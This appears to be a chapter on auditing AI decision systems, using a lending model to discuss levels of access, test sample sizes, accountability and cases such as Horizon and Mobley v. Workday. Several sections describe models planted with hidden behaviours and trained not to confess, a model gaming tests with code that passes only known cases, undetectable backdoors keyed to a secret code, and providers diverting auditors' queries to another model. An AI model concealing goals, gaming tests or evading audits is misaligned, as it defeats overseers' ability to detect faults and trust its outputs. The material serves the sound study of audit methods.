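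## What can different kinds of inspection establish?

An auditor can recompute the reasons in the applicant's letter only if the lender shares the model's points. Some lenders will refuse, and a lender that rents a language model has no parameters to share. What an audit can establish therefore depends on what the lender and its suppliers let the auditor see.

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal parameters and computations. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add two more kinds. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, documents, code and the developer's own test results.

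| What the auditor gets | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changing the first name didn't change the decision in the cases tried | No secret code will get anyone a loan |
| Outputs with probabilities | Changing the name doesn't move the probability of approval, even where the decision stays the same | The probability moved because the name suggests a sex, not for some other reason |
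| Internal parameters | The model gives 4 points for each year at the same address | The past loans behind that number were correctly recorded |
| Permission to retrain or modify | A harmful ability that the developer tried to remove doesn't return after a little more training | The unmodified model has never used that ability on an applicant |
| Training data, documents, logs and staff | The developers tested the model on recent movers before the lender used it | The finished model will judge the next recent mover correctly |

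Some of the kinds of inspection in these rows include others, but not all do. Anyone who has the parameters can also run the model and calculate its probabilities, but OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without showing them its parameters. An auditor could read every document the lender owns and still not know what the model does with a particular application.

### What a given number of tests can show

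Suppose a model approves 50% of long-settled applicants and 45% of recent movers, and an auditor with black-box access wants to detect this gap from random applications in each group. By the usual conventions, the test should report a gap only 5% of the time if the two rates are really equal (its significance level), and should find a real gap 80% of the time (its power). The auditor then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)²

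= 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

applications per group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much individual decisions vary. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps are expensive to detect: a gap of 1 point, between 50% and 49%, would take about 39,000 applications per group. With only 300 per group, the auditor would miss the 5-point gap about three times in four, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the lender treats the groups equally.

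Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and point out that the starting presumption determines who benefits from missing evidence. If the auditor presumes that a lender complies until the data prove otherwise, the lender gains by supplying as few records as possible. If the auditor presumes the opposite, the lender has to supply enough records to show that any gap is acceptably small. Cen and Alur also warn about repeated testing. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at 5% significance has a 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model treats every group equally.

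Invented applications can be more efficient than real ones. The auditor can submit each application twice, changing only the first name, as in the hiring audit described earlier. If the change turns an approval into a refusal in 6% of pairs and does the reverse in 1%, about 220 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point difference. But this tests a different claim, because a model that ignores names would pass even if it disadvantaged women through its other inputs.

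Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 random applications and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001,

so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 0.1%. For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, that could mean 10 failures a month.

The limit also holds only for applications like those in the sample. Suppose the model has the reference-field backdoor described earlier, triggered by a code of eight letters and digits. There are 36^8 (about 2.8 trillion) possible codes. Even if the auditor filled in the field at random in all 3,000 tests, the chance of entering the right code would be about one in a billion.

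Knowing the type of model can help an auditor more than running extra tests. If the auditor knows that the model adds up points, and can see the score, five applications reveal all five parameters. An application with every input at zero scores 500, which is the first parameter, and raising each input by one unit in turn gives the other four. The auditor can then work out the score of every possible applicant. But if someone has added a rule about a secret code, these five tests won't show it, and the auditor's conclusion will be wrong. Casper and colleagues make the general point that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

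### Insufficient, or the necessary minimum?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who learns which inputs auditors will test can correct those outputs without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't study the parts of the system separately. If a filter blocks a language model's discriminatory remarks, auditors can't tell from the outputs whether the model has improved or the filter is hiding the problem. A test that finds a failure may not show its cause, so the developer may fix only the examples the auditor found.

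An auditor who has the model's parameters can calculate how a tiny change to each part of the input would shift the output, make the most effective change, and repeat. This usually finds failures faster than trial and error. It also finds failures that people are unlikely to think of, such as strings of apparent nonsense that bypass a language model's safeguards.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a model that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If a classifier couldn't identify the user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of neutral answers. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a lending model uses an applicant's religion. The test is less informative if the classifier succeeds, because a model may encode an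 applicant's religion without using it in the decision.

Cen and Alur ask what an auditor could learn without the trained model. The training data aren't enough, because the same data can produce many different models, depending on the method and its settings. The training procedure isn't enough either, because it can also produce many different models. Only the trained model shows how a particular system behaves, so they conclude that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. They also favor this access because it exposes few secrets, lets the auditor reuse the same test after the developer redesigns the model, and lets the auditor try situations that haven't happened yet.

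A provider that recognises an auditor's questions can send them to a different model, unless attestation or a cryptographic proof ties the answers to the right one. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they argue that a black-box audit is guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. They contrast the system with a hiring department, whose staff could change their behaviour for the auditor. They do list manipulation among the problems that still need work.

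The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, because it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. Both papers want auditors to see more than outputs when the question requires it. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have questioned it much earlier.

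Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should normally have. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each. Casper and colleagues worry that black-box audits will become the accepted standard and falsely reassure the public. The access an auditor needs depends largely on the claim being tested. An auditor measuring a gap in approval rates needs outputs and a fair sample of applicants, and would learn little more from the parameters, but outputs alone are almost useless for ruling out a secret code.

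### Looking for a flaw that researchers planted

If researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can measure how often investigators find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such experiments from 2025. In one, three out of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

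Four teams are too few to compare kinds of access, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent completed 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

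| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from varied prompts that a second model writes | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages instead of its own, from varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The investigator writes the start of the model's answer, with varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The investigator pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

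Other white-box tools did better than the one in the table, but not consistently. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the milder training against confessing. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points with models that had the stronger training. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from examples and had the stronger training. The agent succeeded with them in only 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

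An auditor with the parameters can also use the black-box tools, so these results don't refute the case for white-box access. The best black-box tools also need more control over the input than an ordinary chat service gives. Some failures came from the investigating agent rather than the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A white-box tool detected signs of programming-contest problems inside the model, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Models that the agent had pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. An auditor of a lender's model could have the same trouble, so access to the parameters is of little use to someone who can't interpret them.

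The benchmark's success rates also don't show how often the agent would falsely accuse a clean model, because all 56 models tested had a planted behaviour. In a real audit, ten guesses per run on a clean model would produce many false accusations.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives some evidence on what auditors can find when they are allowed to retrain a model. Fine-tuning a limited number of parameters worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The method may work less well on behaviour that appears less often, which auditors would find hardest to spot in other ways. Even for models like the seven tested, seven successes in seven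 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

### Backdoors that no inspection would find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that nobody could feasibly find by testing the model or, in certain models, even by examining the parameters.

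For a lender that buys a model from a company it doesn't trust, this means a clean audit can't rule out a backdoor. The proof is about a trainer who controls the training and sets out to deceive. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain such backdoors, or that every backdoor is impossible to find. Someone who only slips false records into the data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think existing detection methods would probably expose such an attempt. Their result about parameters covers a few relatively simple kinds of model. It doesn't cover large language models, but nobody has shown that those are safe. Checking for unequal approval rates or a wrong cut-off is still worthwhile, since ordinary tests can find both.

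A lender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it, for example by training the model a little further, but this may leave the backdoor intact. Goldwasser and colleagues consider having the trainer prove that it trained the model honestly. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof would be harder to arrange if the lender relies on the trainer to design the model.

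A third option is to add small random changes to each input. In the paper's example, a dishonest trainer sells loan applicants advice on how to change a few digits of their application so that the bank's model approves it. A lender could get a similar effect by rounding every requested amount to the nearest $100, which would undo most changes of a few dollars. This fails if the trainer expected it and built the backdoor to respond to larger changes.

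### Records that have to exist before the audit

To find out how a gap in approval rates arose, an auditor needs the developer's records more than the model. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) divides development into eight stages. It lists 15 things that a developer or deployer can disclose, and three kinds of access that let outsiders test those disclosures. The table adapts these to the lender.

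| Stage | What the developer or lender can disclose | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Which borrowers the model is for and how accurate it must be | No direct test |
| Data collection | Where the past loans came from and what counts as repaid | Examine the data |
| Building the training data | Who labelled the loans, which facts the developers used and which records they deleted | Examine the data |
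| Choice of method | The software, its version and its settings | Submit test applications |
| Training | How the developers divided the loans between training and testing | Submit test applications |
| Quality assessment | The results on every agreed measure | Submit test applications |
| Use | When an employee may overrule the score and how an applicant can object | Observe real decisions or send in test applicants |
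| Evaluation in use | Whether the system achieves the lender's goal, such as fewer bad loans | Observe real decisions or send in test applicants |

Hauer and colleagues rate nearly all the disclosures as cheap and the three kinds of access as more expensive, but they count only the cost of publishing, not of testing and documenting. They also acknowledge that if nobody recorded how a dataset was created, it is very often impossible to document this later. The low cost therefore applies mainly to developers who kept records from the start.

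Suppose the original file contained 10,000 loans, including 1,000 to recent movers. A programmer deleted every record without a full address history, which removed 400 of the movers and hardly anyone else. The auditor sees a training set with 600 movers. If the programmer kept neither the original file nor a note of the deletion, the auditor can't tell whether movers were deleted or the lender had only 600 to begin with. Tests can show that the finished model treats movers badly, but not that the deletion was the reason or that anyone approved it.

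Logs of individual decisions have the same weakness. If the bureau corrects the applicant's record from 36 months to 48 and the lender overwrites the old number, nobody may be able to show later which number the model used.

Source code doesn't fill these gaps. Hauer and colleagues distinguish the program that trains a model from the program that applies it to new cases. The training program usually doesn't contain the data or the settings, and with some methods the order in which it reads the records also changes the result. They say auditors usually don't need to read either program, because they can submit invented data and study the decisions.

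While lobbying the European Union on its AI law in 2021, Google made the related claim that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing the system's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Hauer and colleagues' reasoning supports part of it, but only for source code. An auditor who doesn't need the code may still need the parameters, the training data or a record of what the developers deleted.

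### Secrecy, privacy, security and independence

Developers have good reasons to limit access as well as bad ones. An auditor who knows the training procedure could help a competitor copy the model, and Cen and Alur consider the procedure arguably the most valuable secret in a commercial system. Financial auditors handle similar secrets under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Hauer and colleagues describe another safeguard, in which the company regularly puts its current code on a server that only a lawyer can open. Casper and colleagues argue that with such measures in place, auditors may pose less risk than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

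Leaked parameters are also a security problem, because anyone who has them can use the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest leaving the parameters on the developer's computers. Auditors could write their tests using mock versions of the model and data, then send them to the developer's system to run on the real ones. They could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors, already inspects nuclear facilities on site. Remote access still carries a risk, since some internal results would let an outsider reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

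Even black-box access creates a security risk, because people who can run unlimited tests may learn how to game the system. Hauer and colleagues cite other researchers who think developers exaggerate this danger. In lending, more applicants might move their debts to where the bureau doesn't record them, as in the example of the brother's loan.

Privacy matters because the training data and logs describe real people. The lender could let the auditor ask only for totals and averages, but this is not automatically safe. Suppose ten applicants work for the same firm and earn $51,000 on average, and the nine besides the woman in the running example earn $52,000 on average. Then she earns

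(10 × $51,000) − (9 × $52,000) = $42,000.

To prevent this, the system would have to refuse pairs of questions that cover the same people except for one, or add random noise to the answers. Hauer and colleagues expect such protection to raise the cost of access. Noise would also make small gaps between groups harder to measure.

Auditors also need to be free to report bad news. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the company, external auditors hired by the company, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, who are neither. The most independent auditors often have the least access. A lender's own staff can examine everything it has, while a journalist may see only the outputs available to the public. Even the journalists who studied Amsterdam's welfare model relied on the city to run their tests.

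Casper and colleagues take as a model American financial auditing, where the law restricts auditors' conflicts of interest and a public board sets auditing standards. Similar rules could give an auditor hired by the lender good access and some independence, but the lender would still choose the auditor and negotiate the scope of the work. Casper and colleagues therefore also want auditors to publish what access they had and what methods they used. If a lender announces that an independent audit found no gap in approval rates, readers should be able to see whether the auditor compared 1,560 decisions per group or 300.

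## Does inspecting a system settle who is responsible for its decisions?

An auditor with the right records can often find out why a lender refused a loan, but this doesn't settle who owes the applicant an answer. People easily confuse what caused an error, who could have prevented it, and who must answer for it. Inspection mainly shows the cause. It can also help show who could have prevented the error if it covers what each party knew at the time. Deciding who must answer for the error also requires a rule that assigns that duty.

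In the running example, the cause was the fixed date in the credit bureau's software. The bureau could have prevented the error by testing its code, and perhaps the lender could have too, by comparing the number with her other documents. Studying the software further will not settle whether the lender must compensate her for relying on a number it bought in good faith, because that is a question of law and contract.

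### One refusal, four possible causes

Suppose the employee's screen shows "572, refuse", and the applicant should have got the loan. Any of these faults could be behind it:

- The bureau reported 36 months since her last missed payment, and the true number was 48.
- Her record is correct, but someone added false defaults by high earners to the training data. The model therefore gives 2 points for each $1,000 of income instead of 2.5.
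- The provider replaced the version the lender had tested without telling it. The tested version takes off 1.5 points for each percentage point of income that goes on debt, and the new one takes off 2.
- She earns $52,000 and the model correctly gave her 592, but the screen still showed the previous applicant's result.

To distinguish them, an auditor first compares the stored input with the original documents. The auditor then runs the version named in the log on the stored input and checks whether the result matches the stored output. Finally, the auditor compares the stored output with what the screen displayed.

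| Cause | Stored input and documents | Replay and stored output | Stored output and screen | Whose conduct is in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False record | Differ (36 and 48 months) | Both 572 | Both 572 | The bureau; also the lender, if its own documents showed the mistake |
| Distorted training data | Match | Both 572 | Both 572 | Whoever supplied the false loans; whoever trained the model on them |
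| Change of version | Match | Differ (587 and 572) | Both 572 | The provider; also the lender, if it never checked |
| Wrong display | Match | Both 592 | Differ (592 and 572) | Whoever built and tested the screen |

If the record is false, the auditor also reruns the model with the correct number. With 48 months she passes, so the bureau's mistake caused the refusal. If the true number had been 40, she would have scored 576, and the lender would have refused her anyway. The bureau would still have kept a false record, but it wouldn't have changed the lender's decision.

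Distorted training data passes all three comparisons in the table, because a replay repeats whatever the model learned. To expose it, the auditor has to retrain the model without the false loans, which would give her 593. That requires the training data, the training procedure and some idea of which loans are false. Without these, the same clean results could also mean that nobody did anything wrong and the model misjudged her, as even a good model sometimes does.

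The change of version is also harder to spot than it looks in the table. A replay reveals it only if the log still lists the old version. If the log correctly lists the new one, the replay matches the original decision, and the auditor also has to run the tested version to see that it would have approved her.

### Two faults at once, and models that answer at random

Correcting one fault at a time can wrongly clear everyone. For example, another applicant should have scored 590, but a false record lowered his score by 12 points and an unannounced version change lowered it by another 15, so he got 563. Correcting only the record gives 575, and restoring only the old version gives 578. Both are below the 580 cutoff, so the bureau and the provider can each truthfully say that he would have been refused even without their mistake. The auditor has to correct both faults to see that he should have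 got the loan. Four possible faults give 2^4 = 16 combinations to test, which is easy for a points model but could take a lot of computing for a system with many more parts.

A language model adds another problem, because it may recommend approval on one run and refusal on the next. Suppose the auditor runs the application 100 times with the false record and gets 60 refusals, then 100 times with the correct record and gets 30. On average, at least 30 of every 60 refusals with the false record would not have happened with the true one. The probability that the false record caused this particular refusal is therefore at least

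(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 50%.

The probability that the false record caused the decision could be higher, because the model might also have approved some applicants only because of that record. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not could find that the evidence shows a probability of exactly 50 percent, which is not enough. An auditor could repeat the original run instead of estimating if the provider stored the random numbers that the model used and the hardware and software still gave the same results.

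### What nobody can decide when a record is missing

If the lender has overwritten the 36 with the corrected 48, a replay gives 584 instead of the stored 572. A false record would produce this mismatch, but so could a different version of the model, and the auditor can't tell which caused it.

If the log doesn't name the version, the auditor will probably run whatever version the provider currently offers. If that is the unannounced replacement, it will give 572 again, and the auditor won't discover the change. If the lender stored only a screenshot and not the model's output, a replay that gives 592 could mean either that the display was wrong or that a different version was used. If the developer deleted the training data, nobody can tell whether someone distorted the model or it was never very good.

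The applicant controls none of these records. The lender decides whether to keep the input, the output and the display, and the provider decides whether to keep old versions. A party may therefore escape blame because it kept poor records, unless a court or regulator counts the missing record against it.

Even a complete set of technical records may not show who could have prevented the error. Suppose the provider emailed the lender about the new version two weeks in advance, but the email went to someone who had left the company. The replay gives 587 against a stored 572 whether or not the provider sent a warning. The auditor needs the email, the contract and the lender's staff list to see that the lender could have retested the model in time.

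### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm, and she described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applies these barriers to machine learning.

She called the first barrier "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the people whose actions led most directly to a harm may not be the ones who made the important decisions. Machine learning involves even more people, because different teams may define the task, choose the data, train the model, select the best version and monitor it afterwards. They often start from a model that another company trained for general use. If a lender uses such a model and it treats some applicants unfairly, the model's developer can say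 that nobody should have used it for lending, and the lender can say that nobody warned it. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem. The replays above support this view for a system with good records.

A second barrier is the idea that bugs are inevitable, so nobody is to blame for them. This excuse is more plausible in machine learning because even a well-built model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a stated accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs that well, its developers can call every wrong diagnosis expected. A lender whose model is 94% accurate on 10,000 applications a month could say the same about 600 errors. But some of those errors might come from false records that the lender could have caught. Inspecting individual cases, unlike measuring average accuracy, can separate these from errors that no available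 information would have prevented.

People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped to cause the death, but it didn't intend anything. Cooper and colleagues add that mathematics can serve as an excuse in the same way. Their example is Northpointe, which defended its COMPAS scores by pointing to the conflict between fairness measures. That conflict is real, but it doesn't explain why Northpointe preferred one measure or why courts should use the scores at all, and people made both choices. Developers can also alternate between excuses. They can say a wrong refusal was within the expected error rate, call it a bug if a judge doesn't accept that, and return to the error rate if the judge doesn't accept the second excuse either.

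A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability: companies claim strong rights over their software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues point to vendors that refuse independent audits because their models are trade secrets. Inspection doesn't weaken this barrier much. Even if an auditor proves that a vendor's change of version caused a loan refusal, the vendor may still owe the lender nothing under their contract.

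The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often any of these barriers lets someone escape accountability. Its more practical contribution is a list, drawn from the political scientist Mark Bovens, of what a rule has to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For the loan, a rule might require the lender to explain any refusal based on a disputed record to the applicant, and to a regulator if she complains. The accountable party need not be the one who made the mistake. Cooper and colleagues note that a rule may name a party because it can afford to pay, can explain the system or holds a senior position.

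### Responsibility along the supply chain

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines why it is hard to place all the responsibility on the company that uses an AI system. Regulators usually assume that a company knows the risks of its activities and can control them. In an AI supply chain, this knowledge and control are divided among several companies. A model's developer knows many of its weaknesses, but not what each customer will use it for. Other companies may then adapt the model for a particular industry, with less technical skill than the developer. The company that uses the model, such as a lender, knows best how it will use it, but may not know about weaknesses its suppliers have found.

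A lender may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or doesn't know about it either. The risk can also come from a combination of parts that each work as designed. For example, a bureau might start to report "36" for anyone whose last missed payment was 36 or more months ago, and document the change. The model still treats 36 as an exact number, as its documentation specifies. Applicants with long clean records then lose points, although neither supplier broke its own specification. An auditor could find the cause quickly without it being clear who is responsible, unless a rule required someone to test the two parts together.

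Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The company using the system would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft, which supplies AI systems, funded their research, but the proposal would give suppliers more duties, so it doesn't obviously serve Microsoft's interests. The proposal's weakness is that it needs a lot of evidence. A replay can measure a party's contribution, but knowledge and control are harder to establish, especially when suppliers keep their test results secret.

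Someone also has to find out who the suppliers are. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. They consider such a map a necessary step towards accountability, because responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations build a system together. But public documents leave out private deals, so the map is most useful for large model developers. It would probably not include a small lender's contracts with a bureau and a scoring company. The lender could record the supplier and version of every component for each decision.

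### Why the nearest person gets the blame

If nobody can say which supplier is responsible, people may blame the employee who clicked "refuse". Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

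Cooper and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a manufacturer makes the user a scapegoat by saying they misused the product, even though its instructions or interface were unclear or misleading. Their example is accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature whose name suggests that the car can drive itself.

Blaming the employee for the refusal is fair only if she could have detected one of its four causes. She couldn't have detected the distorted training data, the change of version or the wrong display from her screen. She might have noticed the false record, but only if she had a document showing the missed payment and enough time to read it. If she had both and ignored the document, she bears some responsibility, although automation bias makes such lapses predictable and the lender could have designed her work to reduce them. Reed and colleagues likewise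 say the company is responsible for stopping its staff from rubber-stamping an AI's recommendations.

An employee's formal power to overrule a system can also protect its vendor, who can say that the software only makes recommendations and that customers decide. This may be true, but judging how much employees' decisions add requires knowing how often they disagree with the system's recommendations and what they can see when they do.

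### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Programmers wrote its rules, and it used no model trained on data. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, kept their accounts on it. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that its faults made money appear to be missing from branches, and that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison or lost everything they owned, and some killed themselves. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015.

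Before 2000, English prosecutors who wanted to rely on a computer's records had to prove that it was working properly. Parliament then repealed this requirement. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the rule. This presumption sounds reasonable for a familiar device like a clock, but a defendant needs to examine a large accounting system to produce evidence against it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that the subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to find the faults. They knew that the figures were wrong, just as the loan applicant knows when she last missed a payment, but couldn't show why.

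It is uncertain how much of this was due to the presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. The presumption could still have had an effect, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a computer works has no reason to raise the subject. But the old rule might not have protected the subpostmasters. If the prosecution had called a witness to say that Horizon worked, the subpostmasters would still have needed an expert and access to the system to challenge that witness.

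The subpostmasters were also the people nearest to the system, and the courts punished them for its errors. A simpler or more readable program would not have helped them if they still couldn't inspect it. A defendant with full access to a neural network might still not find the fault.

Reform has been slow. The call for evidence ran from January to April 2025, and by September 2026 the ministry's page still listed no outcome. In a House of Lords debate on 10 March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker called it absurd that courts still hold computer evidence to be reliable. The debate also included a request to address the matter in the procedural rules for both civil and criminal courts. According to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, the minister Lord Stockwood has said that work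 is under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", though it is unclear what that conclusion would be.

According to EWI, a British organisation for expert witnesses, the ministry's proposed change would cover evidence that software, including AI, generates, but not evidence that a device merely records. The two could be hard to tell apart. In the lending example, the date of a missed payment is a recorded fact, but software calculated the 36 months from that date, and the mistake was in the calculation.

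Compensation has progressed further than the change in the law. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that by 30 September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of claims. The scheme for overturned convictions will take applications until 31 July 2027. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard, last updated on 13 October, that tracks the public inquiry's recommendations.

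Cooper and colleagues distinguish liability, which means compensating victims, from accountability, which also requires a party to come forward and answer for what it did. For example, a former subpostmaster can receive a payment from a public scheme without hearing from anyone who knew that the figures were unreliable.

### Can a vendor answer for an employer's decision?

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* may help to decide whether the company behind a screening system can be held responsible for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruiting software, and got none. He sued Workday in 2023. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) notes that most employment discrimination suits are against employers rather than vendors. Workday denies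 the claims, saying that its technology considers only job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* puts it, could be considered an employer for the purposes of the case. She reasoned that it might have acted as the employers' agent by carrying out part of the hiring for them. Her ruling determined what the applicants could argue, not what Workday had done. In June 2026 she let most of the later claims proceed too, including claims under California law about jobs in other states.

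The court has not yet approved a class action, although some reports of the June ruling said that one would go ahead. The applicants asked for class status in September. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked the judge to break up a separate group that she had provisionally approved in May 2025, made up of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027.

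The applicants argue that Workday used the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether that logic discriminates, as summarised in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Workday's reply, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), is close to a description of the problem of many hands. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features with different training data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters then decide whom to reject.

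Workday also says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It adds that the data the applicants obtained don't include age, so their expert couldn't analyse age. The court hasn't ruled on these claims. If they are correct, many applicants can't show that the system was involved at all, let alone that it caused their rejections. A log of which features ran on which application would settle whether the system was involved, and only Workday or its customers could have kept one.

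Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applications fail everywhere. If 5% succeeded without screening and 3% with it, applicants would mostly report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer, even though screening had cut their chances by 40%. The success rates for each group of applicants would be much better evidence.

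Employers may still be responsible if the applicants win, since a principal and its agent can both have duties. Workday could win on the present arguments because the claims differ too much to try together, even if its tools discriminate. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday wants the court to dismiss the 15,000 claims in a way that leaves each person free to sue alone, which few could afford to do.

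### Is there no accountability without inspection?

Horizon strongly supports the view that nobody can hold a company accountable for a system outsiders can't examine. Accountability includes explaining a decision, and a court that can't check the explanation has to take the company's word for it.

But the claim is too strong. A law could require the lender to compensate an applicant whenever it refuses her because of a false record, whoever made the mistake. She would have to prove that the record was false and that it changed the decision, but not which of the bureau, the lender or a software supplier was at fault. Reed and colleagues mention a similar UN model law on automated contracts. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

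Access to a system can also fail to make anyone accountable for its decisions. An auditor could publish a perfect replay of how the system refused a loan, but the lender could ignore the replay if no law entitles the applicant to anything.

### Can strict liability make inspection unnecessary?

Under strict liability, a party has to compensate for certain harms even if it did nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms that many people contribute to. They would place it on those best able to prevent the harm, who would then have a reason to be careful, while victims would no longer bear the losses from bad luck. Reed and colleagues object to placing all the obligations on one party, because that party would be liable for things it doesn't know about and can't control.

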